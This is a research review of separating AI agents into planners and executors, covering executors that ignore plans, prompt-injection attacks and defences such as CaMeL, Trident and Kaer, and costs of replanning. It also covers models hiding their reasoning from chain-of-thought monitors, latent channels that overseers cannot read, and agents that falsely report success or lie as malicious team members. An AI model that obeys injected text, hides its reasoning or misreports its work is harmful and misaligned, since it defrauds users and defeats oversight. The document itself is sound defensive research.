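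Oota and colleagues didn't run their checker on these programs because each one hands out the steps in the right order by design. But a language model still had to carry out each step, and it could misread or ignore one. Agents with a fixed list also often ran out of time, and they finished every step in only 54% to 73% of the household tasks.

### A robot that ignored its waypoints

An executor can ignore its plan and still succeed. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, found this in a system they built to control robot arms. The planner takes camera images and an instruction, such as where to put an object, and writes up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint gives a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and how many steps the movement should take. A smaller model, the executor, turns each waypoint into movements. The executor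 also receives the planner's internal encoding of the images and instruction, so the two are not strictly separated.

The researchers erased each target by replacing it with the arm's current position, while keeping the images and instruction the same. The executor generates its movements from random noise, so they vary slightly even when nothing else changes. This variation provided a unit of measurement:

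$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{typical change in the actions after editing the plan}}{\text{typical change in the actions after redrawing the noise}}.$$

An overseer who checked every target would have had almost no control over where the robot's arm went. Erasing the target had 0.6% of the effect of redrawing the noise, while swapping the main camera image had 281% of that effect and swapping the instruction had 158%. In 500 simulated trials, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time with the targets and just as often without them.

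During training, the executor could work out the right movement from the images and instruction alone, so it never had to use the target.

Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the target directly into every layer of the executor. Sensitivity rose to 348%, but the executor's response to the camera fell to 27% of its previous level and the robot succeeded in only 15% of trials. The researchers blame a shortcut that the executor could take in training. The distance from the arm to its target is roughly the sum of the movements the executor is learning to produce, so it could produce the right movements by dividing up that distance, without using the camera images. When it controlled the robot, it followed the target without using the images to correct its movements, and every failed trial ran out of time.

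A more restrained version worked better. The researchers made the target inexact during training, hid it 15% of the time, and let the direct route influence only the early stage of generating a movement, which sets its rough direction. Sensitivity was now 42.6%, the executor kept 82% of its response to the camera, and success rose to 96.2%. Erasing the targets lowered success by 7.4 points, to almost 89%, so the robot was now using the plan but could still complete most trials without the targets. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences in success may be due to chance.

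### Obeying the plan or responding to the world

An executor that can see its surroundings can correct a slightly wrong plan, but it can also learn to disregard the plan and act on what it sees. An executor that depends heavily on the plan is less able to correct mistakes. The third version of the robot responded to both the target and the camera, which shows that training can improve the balance.

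The programming agents faced a similar conflict. GPT-5 mini skipped reproducing the bug mostly on easy bugs, where the report often showed where the fault was. Every model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. Given the standard plan, the model wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing the code in a failed attempt to pass that test. Liu and colleagues advise developers to monitor how closely agents follow their plans rather than maximise it, because a good agent sometimes departs from its instructions.

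That advice suits developers who mainly want working code. But when an overseer relies on the plan for safety, even a helpful departure is an action that nobody approved, unless the executor only stops early or does less than the plan permits. A robot arm needs some freedom within each step because no list of waypoints can specify every small correction, while payment software needs none to refund $40.

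### Changing the text before an action

A few words can strongly affect what a model does next. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The researchers could interrupt its reasoning at any point, make it answer immediately, and measure the probability it gave each direction.

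One test paired the grid from one decision with the start of the model's reasoning from another decision, which had led to a different move. The model gave the move that went with that reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that went with the grid 13% to 17%.

Another test added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. Where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, the sentence changed its preference every time. Where that probability was at least 95%, the sentence still changed its preference in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. But the model had to answer straight after reading the added sentence, so it could not reason further and notice the mistake.

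This is encouraging for anyone who wants executors to obey plans, but it also means that a sentence from another source could redirect an executor just as easily. The edit is also unusually direct because it names the action.

Text has less influence on a model's decision when the model must work out what the text implies and can still see the original problem. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models write an intermediate structure before each decision. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model filled in a list of true-or-false criteria, and a fixed rule converted the list into a mark. The researchers then changed an entry and checked whether the model's decision changed as the rule required.

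On a fact-checking task, the models' decisions agreed with their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but agreed both before and after the checklists were edited only 49% of the time. The average gap between these two rates was between 18 and 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The gap was widest for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on a task where it traced a short program step by step and predicted the output. Its prediction matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The researchers think capable models worked out the answer directly from the program and ignored the trace.

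A more capable executor may depend less on its plan if it can also see the task. Telling the models to prioritize the edited text helped little. The gap nearly disappeared when the models only had to pass the text to a tool that applied the rule. Strict separation addresses this problem by hiding the original task from the executor.

Models were also more likely to follow an edit that made a correct structure wrong than one that corrected a mistake. An overseer who repairs a faulty plan therefore can't assume that an executor with access to the task will use the repaired version.

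An executor that sees only the plan has the opposite weakness, because it can't recognise a bad plan. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an informal test, with no measured success rate, in which researchers altered an agent's stored plan just after the agent had written it. The agent followed the altered plan to the end without objection, since it had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict it. Under strict separation, an executor always lacks such evidence, so the software connecting it to the planner must ensure that it receives exactly the text that the overseer approved.

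### Testing whether the plan causes the actions

To find out whether an executor follows its plan, developers have to change the plan, keep everything else the same and see whether the actions change. Comparing a plan with the actions that follow can't show that the plan caused them, because the executor might have done the same thing anyway.

Deleting the plan is the simplest way to test whether an executor follows it, but the result can be misleading. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) used simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent could usefully look up either of two records first. They wrote a pair of plans for each task, one putting record A first and the other putting record B first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Deleting the A-first plan lowered the rate by only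 6 percentage points, which would suggest that the plan hardly mattered, but replacing it with the B-first plan lowered the rate by almost 91.

The agent's default choice also depended on the order of the records. In a related test without a plan, Luna chose A first in 96.7% of runs, but never did when the order was reversed. The plans completely determined its choice in both orders, but they didn't clearly make the agent more useful. On a set of complete retail tasks, it succeeded 80.0% of the time without a plan, and 77.8% and 75.6% of the time with the two plans. Developers therefore have to measure both whether an agent follows its plan and whether the plan improves its results.

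Deleting a plan also shortens the context and changes its structure, and either change could affect the model's behavior. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) recommends further comparisons, including with filler text of the same length, plans with their steps shuffled, and paraphrased plans.

For the shop, developers could put these ideas together in a sandbox where no real money moves:

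1. Run the plan "refund order 311, $40" several times without changing anything, to find out how much the executor varies on its own.
2. Change the order to 312, and separately change the amount to $60. The payment should change in exactly the same way each time.
3. Replace the plan with irrelevant text of the same length. The executor should pay nothing. If it still refunds order 311, it must be getting that instruction from somewhere else.
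4. Reword the plan without changing its meaning. If the payment changes, the executor may be misreading the plan or responding to a message hidden in its wording.
5. Keep the plan the same and change the customer's file or the planner's reasoning. If the payment changes, the planner may have a side channel.

The robot's original executor would have failed such a test immediately because changing its target barely affected its movements, although its success rate did not reveal the problem. To test an executor that is meant to respond to its surroundings, developers would also need to change what it sees and decide in advance which responses the plan allows.

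Passing a test on one-line refund plans would be weak evidence that an executor follows longer plans, given how quickly the agents in the simulated home stopped following theirs. Developers would need to test the executor on plans as long as the ones they intend to use, with its context as full as it would be in real work. An executor with bad aims could still follow every plan in the sandbox and disobey later, if it can tell the sandbox from real work.

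## How much ability does an agent lose when it must act from a written plan?

An executor that always follows its plan will do so even after events have made the plan wrong. The shop's refund avoids this problem because the planner reads the complaint before it writes "refund order 311, $40". The problem arises when an agent has to plan before it reads the data, or when something unexpected happens halfway through. Developers can accept that the agent will fail at such tasks, or they can let it change the plan based on some of what it learns, which also gives attackers a way to change the plan.

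### The caterer's email

*Trident* uses a request about a team event to illustrate the problem. Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded an email from the caterer that contains an invoice and a few requests. The user asks the agent to do what the caterer wants, pay from the team's account and tell Jane when everything is finished.

Before reading the email, a planner can't tell how many requests it contains or which tools they require. The planner can write a program with branches, but only for requests it can guess.

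An ordinary agent reads the email and acts on it. Suppose an attacker has added a line with new bank details and another asking for a list of the guests with their dietary and access needs. Both lines look like something a caterer would send, so the agent may wire the money to the attacker and send out the guests' personal data. A plan written before the agent reads the email prevents both mistakes, but it also stops the agent from doing most of what the caterer legitimately asked for.

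Requests differ in how much they leave to the data. "Tell Jane I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing to the data, so a fixed plan is enough. The request about the caterer settles who sent the email, which event it concerns and which account pays, but leaves the actions open. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything open. No rule can then always separate the user's wishes from an attacker's, because the user never said what they wanted done.

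### What the benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel. Few of them require an agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (2026) counts 6, while the Trident paper counts more broadly and finds 20 tasks that depend on data. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent stick to its first plan.

The Trident researchers built ReplanInject to test the opposite case. Its 45 tasks fall into four groups:

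- 2 tasks name every action in the request.
- 22 name the action but leave a condition or choice to the data, such as whether a venue has confirmed.
- 18 leave the data to determine which actions to take and how many.
- 3 say only where to look.

The attack is always in text that the agent has to read. Each task has two attacker goals and four styles of injection, which makes 360 attacked runs and 45 ordinary ones. The researchers ran the whole set three times. These are their results with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

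| | No defence | CaMeL | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 82.5% | 42.3% | 68.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 56.9% | 46.4% | 64.0% |
| ReplanInject tasks completed, no attack | about 86% | 7.4% | 60.7% |
| ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | 20.2% | 9.8% | 54.2% |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 34.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks on ReplanInject | 68.1% | 0% | 4.1% |

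CaMeL, which writes its whole program before reading any data, completed about half as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent and very few ReplanInject tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did little better, completing 46.4% of AgentDojo tasks and 8.9% of ReplanInject tasks.

CaMeL's rules about data contributed to these failures, as did its fixed plan. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs, counting those with and without attacks. Another 574 runs, more than half of the failures, ended when its data policy blocked a call that depended on untrusted data but contained nothing from the attacker. In 377 more, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. CaMeL lost less on the industrial tasks described earlier, where Peters-Gill and colleagues used no such rules.

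Better documentation can avoid part of the loss. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner must write the code that reads the output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of what each tool returns before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks. They regard this as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

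A single plan can also handle more surprises than these results suggest. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the approach can work even for agents that operate a computer, whose screen keeps changing. The planner writes a program that observes the current state, verifies it and then acts. This becomes difficult when the request doesn't describe the starting state, because the number of branches can grow exponentially. Ten separate yes-or-no unknowns could require 1,024 paths through the program.

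### How Trident lets data change the plan

Like the dual LLM design, Trident has a planner that never reads untrusted text and a reader that has no tools. A third model, the policy writer, sets rules for the task. Ordinary software, the reference monitor, passes information between them and checks every action. With the caterer's email, it works like this:

1. The policy writer receives the user's request, the list of tools and a root policy written by an administrator. It allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor already on file, and emails to Jane and that vendor's contact. It finishes before anyone reads the email.
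2. The planner asks for the email and receives a handle, which is a name that stands for the sealed text.
3. The planner sends the reader a form with several questions. Questions with a fixed list of answers come back openly, such as whether the email contains an invoice and which of three vendors sent it. The amount due and a draft reply stay sealed, because they could contain anything.
4. The planner looks up that vendor in records that no attacker can change. This activates the rule allowing a payment to the account in those records.
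5. The planner proposes the payment, using the handle in place of the amount. The monitor checks the real amount against the limit, makes the payment and tells the planner only whether it worked. The planner then chooses its next action.

If the planner tries to pay the attacker's account, the monitor blocks the payment because the account number came from the email instead of the vendor's record. Some proposed calls, such as a second payment to the same caterer for a small damage fee, satisfy the root policy but not the rules for this task. The monitor sends those to the user, who sees the exact call and can approve it once. During the task, nobody can approve a call that breaks the root policy.

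Tags like CaMeL's don't work well for an agent that keeps replanning. In a program, developers can limit a tag to the branch that depended on the private or untrusted value. A replanning agent bases each decision on everything it has learned so far, so every later action would inherit every earlier tag and the task would soon stall. Trident instead limits how much the planner learns.

### A budget in bits

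The monitor counts each answer the planner receives against an influence budget, $\beta$. An answer with $r$ possible values uses $\log_2 r$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer uses one bit and a choice among three vendors uses about 1.58. Sealed text uses none because the planner never sees it. A second budget, $\sigma$, covers replies about whether an action worked. Each of these replies uses one bit if hidden data could have affected it.

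If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker can choose among at most

$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

observable traces. A trace records the planner's proposals, the replies it received and the calls that ran, but not the contents of sealed text.

Suppose $\beta=3$ and $\sigma=2$, which allows at most 32 traces. The caterer form uses 2.58 bits of influence, and learning whether the form and the payment worked uses two bits of feedback. Together, these 4.58 bits allow at most $2\times3\times2\times2=24$ traces. The attacker can pick the most harmful of these, which might send the payment to the wrong vendor. The planner can't ask another yes-or-no question, because only 0.42 bits of influence remain.

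Real tasks use more bits. In one recorded run, the planner had to pay the cheapest of two equipment suppliers that could deliver on time. It used one bit on each supplier's deadline and 2.8 bits on finding the chosen supplier among six past payments. The monitor counted another six bits for the number of records in the reply to the payment. With four bits of feedback, the total was 14.8 bits, enough for roughly 28,000 traces. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 of feedback, depending on the model. Even the low ends of these ranges, 24 bits in total, allow almost 17 million traces.

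The researchers set both budgets too high to run out in these tests, so only the sealed text, the rules and the user's approvals stopped attacks. When they replayed the GPT-4.1 runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, completion under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0% and successful attacks fell from 4.1% to 3.1%.

The bound also doesn't cover changes to sealed values. An attacker who can alter the invoice can raise the amount to $5,000 without changing the trace. The bound limits only the email's influence on the planner, not the planner's influence on the actions. The root policy applies even to a malicious planner, but that planner could still do anything the rules allow.

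### Completion, approvals and cost

The next table covers attacked ReplanInject runs. The Trident figures assume a careless user who approves every request.

| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, Trident | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Trident | Approval requests per Trident run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 54.2% | 68.1% | 4.1% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 64.4% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.18 |
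| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 4.8% | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 74.2% | 26.0% | 3.9% | 1.08 |

No attack would have succeeded if the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. But only 5.7% to 8.8% of requests showed such a call, so a user who has grown used to harmless requests might approve a harmful one without reading it.

Under attack, Trident completed more tasks than the undefended agent with all four models. Without an attack, its completion rate with GPT-4.1 was about 25 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Most of its failures were on the 18 tasks in which the data determines the actions, where it completed 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs.

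Of the 48 failed runs the researchers read, 27 failed because the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and 18 because the reader gave a wrong answer or the planner stopped early. Only one failed because it needed text that Trident keeps sealed, so hiding the text rarely made a task impossible. It may still have made mistakes more likely, since the planner had to choose from a few short answers without seeing their context.

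When users could approve actions that its policy would otherwise block, FIDES, a rival design, completed 75.2% of attacked runs with Sonnet 4.5, more than Trident did. But in 90% of those runs, its planner had read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that the user's review was the only check.

With GPT-4.1, a ReplanInject run cost about 10 cents under Trident and 1.3 cents without a defence. Trident's cost ranged from 10 to 24 cents across the four models. An average run took 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5.

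### Would newer models make this unnecessary?

To measure what a defence adds, the researchers needed attacks that worked without it. They therefore avoided the latest models, whose developers train them to resist the kinds of injection used in these benchmarks. An obvious objection is that a developer could use a newer model instead of Trident and avoid the loss of ability.

The AgentDojo results support this objection. Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks without any defence, so Trident could not improve on that. Trident lowered task completion from 86.6% to 79.4% when there was no attack, and it made each run 2.7 times as expensive.

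But the same model carried out 12.9% of the attacks in ReplanInject, where an injection can look like part of the job. Resistance to one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to others. A much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not protect an undefended team of agents in *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), where attacks succeeded 65% of the time. The attacker in that study had more power, though, since it controlled one of the agents instead of just some text, and some of its goals were mild, such as having a subtask reassigned.

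Training a model to resist injection also doesn't help if the planner itself has bad aims. A root policy gives an overseer a limit that will hold against new attacks, which a low attack success rate in testing does not.

### A fixed list of failures

Mallick and colleagues' system, Kaer, restricts what a planner can learn when its plan fails. The planner divides a task among specialised agents, any of which might be malicious. An agent that can't finish its subtask must choose an explanation from a fixed list that includes "information not found" and "endpoint access denied", so the planner never reads the agent's own words.

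The planner then repairs the plan using seven operations. It can run a subtask again, reword its instructions, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier results a subtask receives. It can't change completed subtasks. Software checks the new plan against the policies for the task and the agents before anything runs.

An agent can report 12 kinds of failure. Naming one gives the planner at most 3.6 bits of information, but an agent may name several at once, which raises the limit to about 12 bits. A malicious agent can also lie, for example by repeatedly reporting a missing input to try to get more of the other agents' results, though each report counts against a limited number of repairs.

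Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on Cintra, a set of 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that the request doesn't mention. In one, the user wants a company's quarterly revenue, which appears only on a web page for investors. They also tested a version of Kaer in which agents explained their failures in free text.

| System, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer, fixed list | 64.3% | 92.3% |
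| Kaer, free text | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Magentic-One, no defence | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| ControlValve, rules fixed in advance | 54.3% | 69.8% |

The two versions of Kaer differed only in whether agents reported failures with a fixed list or in free text. The fixed list lowered completion by 10 points and raised the share of attacks blocked by almost 17 points. The drop in completion is uncertain because each version had only 70 runs without an attack. For GPT-5.6 Terra, completion was slightly higher with the fixed list than with free text (65.7% against 60.0%), but for DeepSeek-V4 Pro it was 10 points lower.

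Kaer rarely solved six of the tasks with either GPT-5.6 model. Most of these needed a fact that an agent could discover only while working, such as where the missing data was. The list can't express a location, so the planner couldn't send another agent there. Agents might solve some of these tasks by passing the location to each other under seal, as Trident does with an invoice amount, but the sealed text could then carry an attack to the next agent.

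In the sixth task, a month of customer complaints was split between a mailbox and a database. The first plan left out one of the sources, but every agent reported success, so Kaer never replanned. The researchers later added a model that reads each result and either accepts it or reports a failure from the same list. This raised the number of completed runs from 29 to 38 of 70 with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, whose agents often reported success with faulty work. It made little difference to completion with the other two models.

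### The price of changing an approved plan

Replanning also creates work for an overseer, who may have approved the plan being replaced. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) accounts for this work in a mathematical theory of what an agent should do when its plan breaks. The agent can repair the plan, write a new one, or give up and perhaps hand the problem to a person.

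Let $n$ be the number of steps left and $d$ the share of them that the damage reaches. A new plan is worth $V$ and costs $c_P$ to write. A repaired plan is worth less by an amount $\Delta(d)$ and costs $c_R(d)$. Repairing changes a share $\delta_R(d)$ of the steps, while replanning changes a larger share, $\delta_P$. The "stability price", $s$, is the cost of each changed step to people or other agents who relied on the old plan. The value of each option is then

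$$
\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{repair}} &= V-\Delta(d)-c_R(d)-s\,n\,\delta_R(d),\\
U_{\text{replan}} &= V-c_P-s\,n\,\delta_P,\\
U_{\text{abandon}} &= W,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $W$ is what the agent gets by giving up.

Repair becomes less attractive as the damage spreads. The best policy is therefore to repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage, or give up if even a new plan isn't worth its cost. If the stability price is high enough, repair beats replanning at any depth. Setting the first two lines equal gives the price at which repair becomes the better choice:

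$$s^*=\frac{\Delta(d)+c_R(d)-c_P}{n\,[\delta_P-\delta_R(d)]}.$$

Suppose ten steps remain. A repair would change two of them and a new plan would change eight. After computing costs, the repaired plan is worth $4 less than the new one. Repair changes six fewer steps, so it is better if each changed step costs the overseer more than about 67 cents ($4/6). That is one minute's work for someone who earns $40 an hour.

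Language models are making new plans very easy to produce. Tewari shows that if planning uses no resources and changes carry no penalty, an agent should replan after almost every disturbance. It would keep replacing the plan that the overseer approved, even for a tiny improvement. Tewari therefore recommends that developers measure how much each revision changes the plan and penalize the agent accordingly.

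This argument holds only if the overseer can review just the changed steps. If any revision means reading the entire plan again, a repair takes as long to review as a new plan. Developers who want repairs to save the overseer time need to show exactly what changed.

The amount of rechecking after a fault also depends on the plan's structure. If ten steps form a single chain, a fault in a randomly chosen step means rechecking 5.5 steps on average, counting the faulty step and everything after it. If the ten steps form five independent two-step chains, the average is 1.5. These are upper limits, because an equivalent substitute for the faulty step may leave the later ones intact.

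Tewari proved these results and checked them numerically but ran no experiments with agents. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested travel-planning agents on itineraries disrupted by cancelled flights, full hotels and closed attractions. With one disruption, software that repaired the itinerary succeeded nearly as often as the best system that replanned from scratch, and it kept much more of what the traveller had accepted. According to Tewari, repair methods kept 86% to 92% of the itinerary and replanning kept 57% to 65%. Replanning did better only when several disruptions occurred together and the planner used the strongest model. This pattern is consistent with the theory, but Tewari didn't fit the model to these data, so they don't test its exact thresholds.

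### Splitting an agent when nothing attacks it

Separating a planner from an executor can also reduce quality on ordinary tasks, because neither part has the full record of the work. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared three agents built on GPT-4o. The first used one model for everything. The second had a planner and an executor that shared a memory. In the third, the planner, executor and memory were all separate. Each agent attempted 15 tasks at each of six levels of distraction.

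All three completed every task, so any loss was in the quality of their work. With few distractions, the single agent scored higher than the fully split one on all five quality measures. The largest difference was in filling in the details of tool calls correctly, where the single agent scored 8.08 out of 10 and the split one scored 7.12. For planning, the scores were 4.77 and 4.63. Sompalle suggests that GPT-4o used the raw record of its earlier actions as a kind of extra reasoning, and a separate planner doesn't have that record.

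As the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25, the single agent's time per task grew from 71 to 231 seconds, while the fully split agent's grew from 189 to 260. The split agent slowed down less, but it was still slower than the single agent at 25 distractors, the highest level tested. Sompalle nevertheless concludes that separation is better under heavy distraction.

The partly split agent did worst and won on no measure of quality. This arrangement is also the least useful for an overseer, because the shared memory is a side channel. The study was small and used a model from 2024, so it gives only a rough idea of how much ability current agents would lose.

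### What is lost in putting a thought into words

A planner may also have information it can't easily write down. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and turns them into text one token at a time. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) argues that a written plan usually presents a single line of thought and discards the alternatives the model was considering. Some of the words in a plan also serve only to make it read well.

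*Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that a hidden state can carry three to four orders of magnitude more information than text at each step. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 provides about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers provides 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many.

Researchers have therefore built agents that exchange hidden states directly. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts the sender's hidden states into input the receiver can use, without extra training. Such a channel would defeat the purpose of a written plan, since an overseer couldn't read it and it could carry almost any information. *Beyond tokens* reports that the field has settled on text where people need to oversee the result and hidden states for signals between agents. A plan passed from planner to executor is a signal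 between agents that people also need to oversee.

Developers can't infer from the difference in capacity how much ability they would lose by insisting on text, because most of those 65,536 bits may be irrelevant to the executor. The plan "refund order 311, $40", for example, contains everything that payment software could use. The loss is likely to be greatest when the executor has to exercise judgement and would benefit from knowing the planner's doubts, the options it rejected or what it thinks might go wrong. The planner can write these down too, but the overseer then has a longer plan to read.

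A looped language model passes its hidden states through the same stack of layers several times for each token, whereas an ordinary model does so once. This allows a longer chain of unwritten computation between tokens without adding weights. Ouro-2.6B, for example, has 48 layers and normally uses four loops, so each token goes through 192 layers, or 384 with eight loops.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested whether extra loops make written reasoning less informative in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (October 2026). On five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In the hardest tests, it also told the model to hide its use of the guess. A monitor then checked the reasoning for signs that the model had relied on the guess. With the smaller Ouro model, going from four loops to eight lowered the monitor's score from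 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks, three of which used a different kind of cue, stayed fairly steady.

The extra loops didn't make the model much more capable. Its average success rate under the instruction to hide the guess was 66.7% with four loops and 67.2% with eight, so the experiment doesn't show that a model gains ability by leaving its reasoning unwritten. Looped models also weren't less open in general. Another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, averaged 78.8% on the monitor's score, while six ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. That comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in training and ability.

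GPT-6 Astra provides stronger evidence that models can do without written reasoning. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang cite OpenAI's report that its reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, and Neel Nanda's finding that it can solve complex problems without writing out any reasoning. A separate planner with this ability can work out a good plan without first writing pages of reasoning, but if the executor later needs the reason for a step, there may be no written explanation to give it.
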